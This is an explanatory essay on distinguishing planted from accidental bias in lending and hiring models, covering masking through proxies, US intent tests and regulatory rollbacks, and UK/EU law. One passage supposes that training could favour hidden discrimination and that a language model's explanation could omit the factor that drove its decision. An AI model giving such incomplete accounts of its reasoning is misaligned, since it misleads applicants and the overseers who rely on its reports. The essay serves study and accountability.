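# Telling deliberate bias from accidental bias in opaque AI systems

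## What is a deliberately biased model, and why is it hard to recognise?

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies use computer models to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a place on a course or a benefit payment. Here, such a model is biased when people who share a protected characteristic do worse under it without good reason. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which employers, lenders and others may not lawfully base certain decisions. Usually the bias is accidental, because the model was built from records that reflect past prejudice or because a seemingly sensible choice harmed one group more than others. Sometimes the bias is planted, meaning that someone deliberately put it into the model or the rules around it.

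To an outsider, deliberate and accidental bias can look identical, and an organisation that planted a bias has a strong incentive to blame the data. Much of the difficulty arises because someone can add a bias at the same points in a system's development where one can enter by accident.

### How a decision model comes about

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. Its staff, or the firm that builds the model for it, first choose a target, the measurable outcome to predict. If the target is "repays the loan", they must decide whether one late instalment counts as a failure. They then collect examples of past customers and label each one with what happened. Each example also includes input variables, such as income, postcode or years in the same job. Training software searches the examples for combinations of inputs that are associated with one label or the other,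 and the patterns it finds make up the model.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, use a spam filter to explain the process. Developers give the software a million emails, 60% of which people have marked as spam, and it may pick out a message's length, wording, spelling errors or sender as signs of spam. A bank's model works the same way and might give an applicant with a certain mix of characteristics a 5% chance of default.

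The deployer, the organisation that uses the model to make or guide decisions about people, has to turn a prediction such as a 5% chance into a decision by choosing a cut-off above which it refuses. It will usually add its own rules, such as a minimum income or a list of cases that go to a member of staff. If the model is a language model that reads applications and writes assessments, the deployer also gives it written instructions. Staff may have the last word, but Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, warns that people tend to follow a computer's recommendation, sometimes to limit their own responsibility.

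### Where bias gets in

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) lists the points where bias can enter a model, and many later legal writers have borrowed the list. The first is the choice of target, which is what the model is built to predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius develops the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and bad public transport will make them late more often, and the definition will count against them even where they outperform their colleagues. The resulting formula would be the same whether a manager chose that definition without thinking about immigrants or chose it to disadvantage them.

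The labels can carry prejudice too. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes an employer that has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model that treats those past decisions as correct answers will keep rejecting such graduates.

Even honest labels mislead if the sample is unrepresentative. Boston used an app called Street Bump to detect potholes through drivers' phones. In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas relays the researcher Kate Crawford's warning that poorer districts have fewer smartphones, so they would report fewer potholes and get fewer repairs. The city set out to correct for this. Nobody there meant any harm, but an official who did could have left the same gap in the data and said nothing.

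The choice of inputs can also bias a model. Many employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may reveal little about job skills, and members of some groups attend prestigious universities at lower rates. More detailed information about applicants would often correct the error, but it costs money. An employer that keeps relying on university reputation may be saving that money, or it may favour the biased result.

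Some inputs are proxies, meaning that they carry information about a protected characteristic without being one themselves. Postcode is the standard example, since in many cities it correlates with ethnicity. A proxy can also be a combination of variables. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a combination of car model, postcode and birth years that picks out a group in which 90% of people have dark skin. Deleting every proxy is rarely an option, because the same variables often hold information that is legitimately relevant to the decision, and the model is less accurate without them. Proxies are therefore common even in models built without any intent to discriminate, and further tests are needed to show that someone chose a proxy for its link with the group.

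The cut-off and the surrounding rules are set after training and need not depend on the data. A bank may base its cut-off on how much money it has to lend, and changing the cut-off will usually change the gap between two groups' approval rates. A rule or an instruction can introduce a bias even when the model has none, and anyone who examines only the model will miss it.

### Masking

Masking is deliberate discrimination hidden behind a process that looks neutral and data-driven. Barocas and Selbst discuss it alongside accidental discrimination because it works through the same mechanisms. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues (2017) describe it as intentional discrimination disguised as unintentional, and note that a prejudiced decision-maker could "skew the training data or pick proxies for protected classes". They find the design stage even more worrying, because people build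 models by trying one version after another, and an odd choice does not stand out in such exploratory work.

Barocas and Selbst thought masking, or disguising deliberate bias, was a lesser problem than accidental bias. They told the Commission that job discrimination is already so hard to prove that a consciously prejudiced employer would gain little from a complex and costly disguise, whereas accidental bias is likely to be far more frequent and easier to overlook. That seems right as far as it goes, but no count supports it, and any count would miss successful masking. Their argument about cost also applies only to an employer who would have to build the disguise. It doesn't cover one who buys an ordinary model, finds that it screens out people the firm would rather not hire, and keeps using it.

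### Three histories that end in the same model

Suppose three lenders run the same model, and it refuses applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. At the first lender, managers wanted that outcome and chose the inputs to get it. At the second, an analyst found the gap in testing, and managers kept the model because it made money. At the third, nobody checked for a gap. An applicant who sends the same form to all three will get the same answer. The lenders differ in what their staff knew and wanted, and in whatever emails, test results and memories remain as evidence of it.

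An accidental bias can become a known one without any change to the model. Amazon built a tool to screen CVs, found in testing that it disadvantaged women, and scrapped it. Had Amazon kept the tool, the software would have been the same, but the company would have been using a bias it knew about. Evolv, a firm that predicted staff turnover for employers, found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. It removed the variable because it knew that distance could track race, owing to residential segregation. According to Barocas and Selbst, other companies went on using distance for the same purpose. Inspecting those models alone would not show whether the companies had noticed the link with race.

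Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online service depending on where the customer lived. ProPublica found that customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to face the higher prices, regardless of income. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks the company probably did not set out to discriminate and may just have tested which neighbourhoods would pay more. This inference is based on a plausible business motive, not on the company's records.

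An early case shows why deliberate bias is hard to recognise. In the 1980s an employee of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to sort applications. The employee studied the human selectors' choices over several years and adjusted the program until its choices resembled theirs, which meant giving negative weightings to women and to applicants who were not white. The stated aim was consistency. The Commission for Racial Equality, the British equality regulator of the time, investigated and concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. It is still unclear whether the bias was wanted. The programmer entered the weightings knowingly, but did so to copy colleagues whose own prejudice may have been unconscious. Later accounts also disagree about how the program acquired the weightings. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who quote the Commission's report, say the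 employee entered them by hand, while the 2018 study for the Council of Europe describes a program that learned the pattern from old admission files. Only in the first account did a person make a choice about race and sex. These uncertainties remain even though the case was formally investigated and the program was simple enough to read.

Training might also produce a bias that looks hidden although no person chose it or hid it. Training software keeps changes that improve a model's score, so if developers penalise obvious forms of discrimination and overlook subtler ones, training can favour the subtler ones. A language model's written explanation of its decision may then omit the factor that drove it. This is more speculative than models inheriting prejudice from old records, which investigators have documented many times, and nobody knows how often it happens in systems that make real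 decisions. Still, an investigator who finds a well-concealed bias could be wrong to suspect that someone wanted it concealed.

### Two legal categories

US law sorts these histories into two categories. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Lawyers usually call it intentional discrimination. A person who sues on this ground has to show why the decision-maker acted, and a gap in outcomes is rarely enough to prove that.

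Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. It can be shown without proof of intent. According to *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a report by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a US civil rights coalition, such a practice is unlawful unless it serves a substantial and important interest and no less discriminatory design exists.

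The lender that wanted the gap falls under disparate treatment, while the lender that never looked can at most face a disparate impact claim. Whether the lender that noticed the gap and did nothing falls under disparate treatment depends on what courts accept as intent. Europe's nearest equivalent to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that it can stay hidden from the organisation as well as from the victim.

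### Whose intent?

The deployer of a model is often not its developer. A company that buys a screening tool inherits the developer's choice of target, training data and most inputs, and some effects of those choices appear only once the tool is in use. Either the developer or the deployer may therefore be responsible for a deliberate bias. A developer could plant a bias without its customers' knowledge. A deployer could add a cut-off, a rule or its own tainted records to a decent product. A deployer could also choose a product because of the gap it produces between groups, making the bias deliberate on the deployer's part even though the developer introduced it by accident.

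Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen applicants, shows the split between a tool's supplier and its users. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections over several years. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Old Law, New Bias* summarises his claim that Workday's screening algorithm rejected people because of race, age and disability. The suit names Workday, although the employers did the hiring.

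Sometimes a bias has more than two possible sources. In 2015 Datta, Tschantz and Datta simulated internet users who were identical except that some declared themselves male and others female. Google showed the simulated men more ads for a coaching agency that promised large salaries. Google, the advertisers, the websites and the users' own behaviour all affected the result, and the researchers could see too little of the system to tell which had caused the difference.

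### Secrecy and complexity

Two things kept those researchers, and keep most outsiders, from seeing inside. One is secrecy, where somebody knows the target, inputs, cut-off, instructions and internal test results but will not share them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call this deliberate opacity. They find that organisations excuse it by claiming trade secrets or by warning that applicants who understand a system will "game" it to win results they do not deserve. Either concern can be genuine, but it can also hide bias or careless work, so they argue that nobody should accept such claims at face value, whether from developers or deployers.

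The other obstacle is complexity. A large model may contain so many interacting numbers that no one, including its builders, can tell from them why a given applicant failed. Because no insider has the answer, an order to hand over the model would not by itself reveal it.

Secrecy is usually a more serious obstacle than complexity to judging intent, because it hides the evidence that would show a purpose: who proposed a variable, what the tests found, and what the managers said about it. Complexity hides the workings of the finished model, including any bias that someone planted in the training data and never wrote down. But it does not hide the choice of target, the source of the data or the rules around the score. Cofone and Strandburg think that people often overstate technical opacity, since a developer can disclose a good deal about even the least readable model. A deployer that says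 "nobody can explain it" may be telling the truth about the model while withholding everything that bears on its own motives.

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that a person's "holistic judgment" is nearly impossible to take apart, whereas an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and a tester can measure its biases under controlled conditions. This makes disparities easier to find, but helps much less in establishing whether anyone intended them. Cofone and Strandburg propose that organisations use this advantage to report how their error rates differ between groups, which they can do without exposing trade secrets or helping applicants to cheat. Large differences would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could rebut by explaining the differences.

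## What does the law mean by intent?

A gap between two groups' refusal rates is evidence of an effect. Over fifty years, US judges have developed tests for what else a person must show before a court will treat that effect as intentional. The tests come from cases about police exams, zoning and job refusals, and they concern what a person or an official body was trying to do. Lawyers now have to apply them to models, and each test requires different evidence.

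### Purpose and effect

*Washington v. Davis* (1976) concerned a written test of verbal skill for police recruits in Washington, DC. Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants and argued that this made the test unconstitutional. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a public body violates equal protection only if it acts with a discriminatory purpose. Judges may infer that purpose from all the circumstances, including the effect, but the effect alone will rarely be enough. An auditor who finds that a benefits agency's model refuses one group four times as often has reason to look further but has not yet proved intent.

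The constitutional guarantee binds only public bodies. Private employers and lenders are governed by statutes, mainly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for jobs and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 for loans. Courts deciding disparate treatment claims under such statutes have borrowed much of the constitutional reasoning about purpose.

In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation* (1977), a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone a plot for subsidised housing. Only 27 of its 64,000 residents were Black. The Supreme Court accepted that officials seldom act for a single reason, so a challenger need only show that race was a motivating factor. It listed kinds of circumstantial evidence that could show this. The right-hand column gives a hypothetical example of each for a lender's model.

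| Evidence on the Court's list | What it might look like for a model |
|---|---|
| Effect of the decision | The model refuses one ethnic group far more often than others |
| Historical background | The lender settled a case about refusals in the same districts a few years earlier |
| Sequence of events | Managers ordered a new model weeks after approvals for the group rose |
| Departures from normal procedure | Staff skipped the validation tests that every other model went through |
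| Departures from normal criteria | Managers insisted on a variable that did not improve the predictions |
| Statements from the time | Emails, minutes, change logs, or the written instructions given to a language model |

Only the first row comes from the system's outputs alone. For most of the rest, an investigator needs the deployer's records and its staff's memories. A claimant's lawyer usually gets those through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other.

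The challengers in Arlington Heights lost. The village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had handled the rezoning request in the usual way, so neither the history nor the procedure suggested a racial motive. An orderly, well-documented development process would similarly help a deployer, even if one of its analysts had secretly planted a bias.

*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) bears most directly on the lender that notices a gap and keeps its model. Massachusetts gave military veterans an absolute preference for many civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. The legislators must have known that the preference would disadvantage women. The Court still upheld it, because discriminatory purpose means more than awareness of consequences. The decision-maker must have "selected or reaffirmed a particular course of action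 at least in part" because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies this distinction to the CV-screening tool that Amazon abandoned. If Amazon had used the tool and an employee had noticed that it favoured men, that knowledge would not have made the bias intentional discrimination. It would have helped a disparate impact claim, because Amazon could have adjusted the tool and so could hardly have argued that it had no alternative.

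Feeney still leaves claimants some room. Because its test includes the word "reaffirmed", a decision to keep a model can count as much as a decision to build one. The Court also accepted in a footnote that when harm to a group is inevitable, a judge may draw a strong inference that the decision-maker wanted it. That inference failed in Feeney, partly because the preference also excluded many men who were not veterans.

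"In spite of" implies that the deployer gained something else from its choice. If the lender's analysts offer managers a second model that is just as accurate and has a smaller gap, and the managers turn it down, the business explanation is weaker, especially if the second model would have earned more. Inertia could still explain the refusal. An email showing that the managers rejected the second model because of the people it would approve would meet the Feeney test outright.

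### Pretext

Someone without such an email can use a sequence of steps from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The claimant first shows that they belong to a protected group, that they applied for a job and were qualified, that they were rejected, and that the employer kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer must then state a legitimate reason and produce evidence of it, but need not prove it. The claimant then has to show that this reason is a pretext and that the real reason was discrimination. Courts developed the sequence for employment cases and have extended it to housing and, less uniformly, to credit.

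A model makes the second step easy for the deployer. "Your score was 41 and our cut-off was 50" is a specific, neutral reason backed by a computer record. The claimant could answer it with evidence that staff waived the cut-off for applicants from other groups who also scored 41, or that the deployer changed its explanation during the dispute. Evidence that the score played no part because a manager had already chosen would be even stronger.

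The Supreme Court held in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000) that a jury may infer discrimination when an employer's explanation is false, on the theory that an employer who lies about a reason is probably hiding a worse one. The inference is weaker when the explanation comes from software, because a deployer may in good faith pass on a language model's explanation that omits the real factor, giving the applicant a false reason without lying. Many federal courts also refuse to find pretext where an employer honestly believed a mistaken reason, so a deployer that sincerely trusted a bad score has a good defence. To defeat it, the claimant needs evidence that somebody knew the explanation was wrong, such as an internal test report that predates the refusal letter.

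### Cause

A claimant must also link the protected characteristic to the refusal. Under the stricter standard, it has to be a but-for cause, meaning that the applicant would have succeeded without it. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) describes this test as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes. The Supreme Court requires but-for cause in age discrimination cases and in claims of race discrimination in contracts under a Reconstruction-era statute. Congress added a looser standard to Title VII in 1991, under which the claimant wins if the characteristic was a motivating factor, even alongside others. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages but is still found to have broken the law. The Supreme Court has not settled which standard governs credit.

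When a model takes the protected characteristic as an input, a tester can apply the but-for method almost literally by submitting the same application twice and changing only that entry. The Title VII standard would be easier to meet, because a small weight on sex among hundreds of inputs could be enough. US law treats the open use of a characteristic as intentional discrimination whatever the motive. In 1978 the Court ruled against a Los Angeles pension scheme that charged women more because women do live longer on average.

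Masked bias is harder to prove because the protected characteristic isn't an input, so changing it doesn't affect the output. The claimant has to look for the cause in the designers' decisions instead. If managers chose postcode as an input to exclude an ethnic group, the but-for standard requires the claimant to show what would have happened without that motive. That means estimating whether the applicant would have passed the model the lender would otherwise have built. An expert would need the training data and the rejected variables to make that estimate, and the two sides would probably disagree about what an honest design would have looked like.

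### Whose purpose counts

All these tests concern a state of mind, which a court can attribute only to people or to the organisations they act for. Software can learn a pattern that tracks race without having any reason, in the legal sense, for doing so. If an AI agent wrote in its working notes that it meant to exclude a group, a court would still ask who had set it up, instructed it or let it carry on.

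*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* lists the people whose intent might matter: those whose past decisions make up the training data, those who selected the data and built and tested the system, and those who use it. The list can change from one decision to the next, because a modern system may draw on different components and datasets each time it runs. A former loan officer's prejudice may remain in the training data, but that does not show that today's lender wants to discriminate, unless a manager chose that data because of the prejudice in it.

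When a biased employee influences a decision, the employer can be liable even if the person who made it was unbiased. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held an employer liable where supervisors hostile to military reservists acted on that prejudice to get a man fired, and succeeded, although the person who fired him did not share it. Courts have used the same reasoning for race and sex. It would also cover a head of analytics who plants a bias in a model that an unsuspecting hiring manager then follows. The Court left open whether an employer is liable when the prejudiced person is only a co-worker, as a junior data scientist may well be.

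If the developer and the deployer are different firms, the developer may have had the discriminatory purpose but made no decision about the applicant, while the deployer made the decision without knowing of the purpose. Neither firm would then meet both parts of the claim. One answer is to treat the developer as the deployer's agent. In 2024, the federal judge hearing Derek Mobley's suit against Workday accepted that a software vendor could be liable in that way and let claims proceed on that basis. Agency makes the vendor answerable for the hiring decision, but the claimant would still have to prove that someone at the vendor wanted the bias. Under Feeney, a deployer that learns of the planted bias and renews the contract only for the low price is acting "in spite of" the bias.

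### Why the question matters more since 2025

People who cannot prove intent have often been able to bring a disparate impact claim instead, which does not require it. In April 2025, US Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It also directed the Attorney General to review the rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. According to The National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026), the Justice Department responded in December 2025 by rescinding the parts that covered neutral policies with discriminatory effects. Willett notes in *Department of Justice Issues Rule Eliminating Disparate-Impact Liability From Title VI* that the department did so without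 the usual public comment period.

The change matters more under Title VI than it would elsewhere because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce those effects rules. Only government agencies can, so when an agency withdraws, nobody is left to bring that kind of claim against the programmes it funds. The Education Department followed in July 2026, and the National Center for Youth Law (2026) and allied groups protested that it too had given the public no chance to comment.

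The change that bears most directly on commercial models came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending. Its official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act used to include an "effects test" that applied disparate impact to lending. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since July 21, deletes the test. Neutral criteria now break the CFPB's rules only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic.

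"Designed or applied" seems to cover both a developer who builds in a proxy and a deployer who uses an innocent variable to keep people out. Because the wording also includes "advantaging", a lender that adjusts its model to narrow a racial gap may now worry that the adjustment is itself intentional discrimination. Lenders were already uneasy about this after *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a fire department exam because white candidates had done much better on it.

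Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the CFPB received opposed the change. Consumer groups, state attorneys general and others objected that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision, and that disparate impact was the practical way to catch discrimination in those cases. The CFPB replied that neutral policies would still be unlawful if they were proxies or pretexts for discrimination. It added that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that might widen access to credit, and that the limit was in any case "a choice of Congress".

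The first reply is right about what remains illegal, but it does not explain how a refused applicant would discover that a variable was a pretext. If the last reply is correct, that difficulty is irrelevant, because a regulator cannot create liability that a statute leaves out. The dispute is therefore about what the statute covers. The CFPB relies on the absence of phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect", which the employment laws contain. Its opponents cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. They also note that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no such phrase. The CFPB answers that other wording in the housing law indicated that the law allowed such claims. It has a respectable case on the text alone, but its reading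 contradicts nearly fifty years of interpretation by the bureau and its predecessor.

An industry commenter asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone could never prove disparate treatment. The agency declined and left the matter to the courts. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that claims would now need evidence such as emails and other documents. That may well prove true in practice, but the rule doesn't require it. The CFPB also declined to confirm that lenders may keep estimating the demographic make-up of their applicant pool to check their own compliance. If nervous lenders stop checking, fewer internal reports will show what managers knew. Their incentive to stop is limited, though, because, as one commenter pointed out, banks still face disparate impact claims from states and private litigants.

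In the rule, the CFPB wrote that "even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behavior". It was arguing that the law's provision on punitive damages does not imply liability for accidents. A claimant might quote this remark against a lender that refused to look at its own results. The remark is weak support, though, because the CFPB was discussing damages, and a lender can disregard the risk of a gap between groups without wanting one.

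Other agencies have taken the same view. The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), a June 12 legal opinion for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), concludes that the Act reaches only intentional discrimination. The FTC polices unfair business practices and enforces the Act against some lenders. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context or use its general power over unfair practices against discrimination. It will still bring disparate treatment cases under the Act, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*.

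Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs, two of them firms that help lenders test for bias, filed the first in Washington, DC, in May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments are scheduled to run until January 12, 2027. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the plaintiffs may have trouble showing that the rule harms them directly enough to give them standing to sue, and notes that a judge dismissed an earlier housing case by the Alliance on that ground.

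The second suit was filed in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts. The rule stays in force while both cases proceed, unless a court sets it aside.

People refused a job or a mortgage can still sue for disparate impact under US law, because Congress wrote it into Title VII and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to housing. Someone refused a car loan or a credit card has a weaker position, and must either persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the credit statute or rely on state law. Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and Romero (2026), in *Mortgage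 Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that lenders complain it pushes them towards race-conscious choices.

### Direct discrimination in the UK and the EU

British and EU law divide discrimination in a similar way but draw the line in a different place. Direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, or "on grounds of" one in the EU's wording. It requires no bad motive. The distinction matters because a deployer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its practice was a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, a defence that is almost never available for direct discrimination.

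In the leading British case, *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so when Mr and Mrs James went swimming at 61, she got in free and he paid 75p. The council's rule did not mention sex, and the council wanted to help people on low incomes and had no hostility towards men. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, still held by three votes to two that this was direct sex discrimination, because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

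In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered an electricity company in Bulgaria that had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them. Elsewhere it placed them at about 1.7 metres. The company said it was preventing tampering. The Court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, and it left the national court to decide whether that was so. It considered the company's statements that Roma people were mainly responsible for illegal connections relevant, among other facts. Under this approach, judges still have to find the reason for the treatment, but the reason need not be hostile, so sincerely believing the stereotype would not help the company.

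*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that some biased models discriminate directly, although lawyers usually treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) develops the argument and separates two forms of direct discrimination in the case law. In the inherent form, the decision uses a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. The Court of Justice treated pregnancy this way in *Dekker* (1990), so an employer that refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant had discriminated by sex, whatever its reasons. In the subjective form, the characteristic influenced the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not.

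The inherent form is easier to apply to models, because a court can examine the criterion without asking what anyone thought. Weerts and colleagues propose that a claimant first show that a model contains such a criterion, perhaps a combination of several variables, and then that the model used it to the claimant's disadvantage. They set the subjective form aside because judges have decided those cases by intuition, on the facts, without developing a test that could be applied to a machine.

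Weerts and colleagues' argument applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. Even where postcode correlates with ethnicity, many people in any district belong to other groups, so using most proxies of this kind would still count as indirect discrimination. Amazon's tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", which is closer to direct discrimination, though a man who coached a women's team would also have lost points. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the Court of Justice has been inconsistent about which criteria amount to direct discrimination, and they offer their framework as a way to spot the clearest cases.

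If a model does use such a criterion, British and EU law would treat the three lenders described earlier the same way. The lender that wanted the gap, the one that found it and the one that never looked would all have discriminated directly, and an applicant could win without learning which kind of lender had refused the loan.

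## When does a proxy variable point to a purpose?

Under US law, it still matters why a lender or employer acted, and a claimant who suspects masking will often begin with one odd input. Suppose a lender's model penalises a shopping habit that is common in one ethnic group. Somebody may have added the habit to keep the group out, or training software may have selected it because it predicted repayment. Statistics can show whether the habit is a proxy for the group, but to learn why it is in the model, an investigator has to find out how it got there.

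### What counts as a proxy

Almost any input carries some information about a protected characteristic, so defining a proxy as any input that does so would cover too much. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares researchers' definitions and separates two properties. "Capacity" is how accurately someone could reconstruct the characteristic from the input. "Use" means that the input affects the model's output. A photograph has the capacity to reveal skin colour, as Weerts and colleagues point out, but a model that analyses photographs need not use skin colour. Tschantz warns that so many inputs and combinations of inputs have some capacity that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag a great many of them as proxies. An auditor who checks 1,000 unrelated inputs against ethnicity, with the usual 5% error rate, should expect about 50 false alarms by chance.

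At one extreme, an input stands in for a group almost entirely. Weerts and colleagues looked for such inputs in a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to test models. One variable records each person's relationship to the householder. Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, 19,715 were male, and of the 2,331 wives, 2,328 were female. A lender that refused every "wife" would be refusing almost only women. Yet a standard measure of the overall link between this variable and sex was only 0.271, where 1 means the two are interchangeable, because other categories such as "unmarried" include both sexes. An auditor who relied on that number could miss how closely "husband" and "wife" track sex.

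British judges treat the use of a proxy as direct discrimination only when everyone it disadvantages belongs to the protected group, though it need not disadvantage every member of that group.

Most inputs correlate with group membership but are also informative in their own right. Income, for example, differs on average between ethnic groups, and it also affects whether a person can repay a loan. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) reports that earlier writers defined a proxy as an input that correlates strongly with a protected characteristic, or that has no predictive value apart from that link, or both. Gillis doubts that anyone can reliably tell whether an input has predictive value of its own, since nobody has a full account of why people default. Even postcode may help predict default because it reflects local swings in house prices.

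### Proxy discrimination that nobody wants

Under the stricter definition in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020), a neutral practice that harms a group is proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the deployer at least partly because it harms that group. A prejudiced lender meets this condition because it wants the harm. An unprejudiced lender also meets it if the protected characteristic predicts something the lender may lawfully consider, such as repayment, because any input that tracks the characteristic will then help predict repayment too. Lawyers and economists call this "rational" discrimination, meaning only that the statistics support it, and the law often forbids it.

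Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are inherited mutations that greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely than other people to carry the variants, so membership predicts claims. It would probably stop predicting them if the model also had everyone's test results, which makes it a proxy for genetic information. Membership is not a proxy for race on this definition, even though Black customers pay more, because its link with race is not what makes it useful for predicting claims. The insurer may know none of this, because it only set the software to predict claims.

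Deleting the protected characteristic does not stop a model from using proxies for it, because training keeps whatever improves the model's predictions. An insurer's model trained without genetic test results will give weight to family history. If the insurer deletes that too, spending, television viewing or location data may partly replace it.

How long a proxy for a protected characteristic stays useful depends on why that characteristic predicts the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the illness, so more data will not make it irrelevant to a forecast of someone's health. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women drive more carefully on average. Once insurers can measure driving directly with devices in the car, sex and its proxies add less to their models' predictions. Sex might also predict performance in a job that requires height, but the employer can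 ask applicants how tall they are. A deployer that could use a direct measure but keeps the proxy has a weaker excuse than one that has no substitute.

Gillis used mortgage applications from a Boston Federal Reserve dataset to test how much information about a deleted variable remains in the others. Gillis removed the variable recording whether an applicant was older or younger than the local median and trained a model to predict it from the rest. Given a random older applicant and a random younger one, the model ranked them correctly 84% of the time. For marital status, the figure was 90%. In a simulated lending model, Gillis then dropped race and the ten inputs most correlated with it. The gap in predicted risk between white and non-white applicants narrowed but did not close.

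Deleting variables can also introduce errors. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 loans from a US online platform that kept race and gender out of its model. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests women were paying more than their risk justified. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same inputs. The substitute overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, and adding race and gender corrected both errors.

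This result qualifies Prince and Schwarcz's claim that a model will "inevitably" find proxies for a deleted characteristic that is itself predictive. Adding race and gender made a difference, so the platform's other inputs cannot have fully reproduced them. The pattern favoured men and Black borrowers, which doesn't fit any obvious motive.

### An invented lender

In this invented example, a lender has 5,000 past applicants from group A, of whom 90% repaid, and 5,000 from group B, of whom 80% repaid. A particular shopping habit is much more common in group B, but within each group, people with the habit repaid exactly as often as people without it.

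| | With the habit | Of whom repaid | Without the habit | Of whom repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 450 (90%) | 4,500 | 4,050 (90%) |
| Group B | 3,000 | 2,400 (80%) | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) |
| Everyone | 3,500 | 2,850 (81.4%) | 6,500 | 5,650 (86.9%) |

Training software that never sees the groups can use only the bottom row. People with the habit repay 5.5 percentage points less often, so a training process meant only to predict repayment would use the habit. A lender who wanted to keep out group B would use it too, because refusing everyone with the habit approves 90% of group A and 40% of group B.

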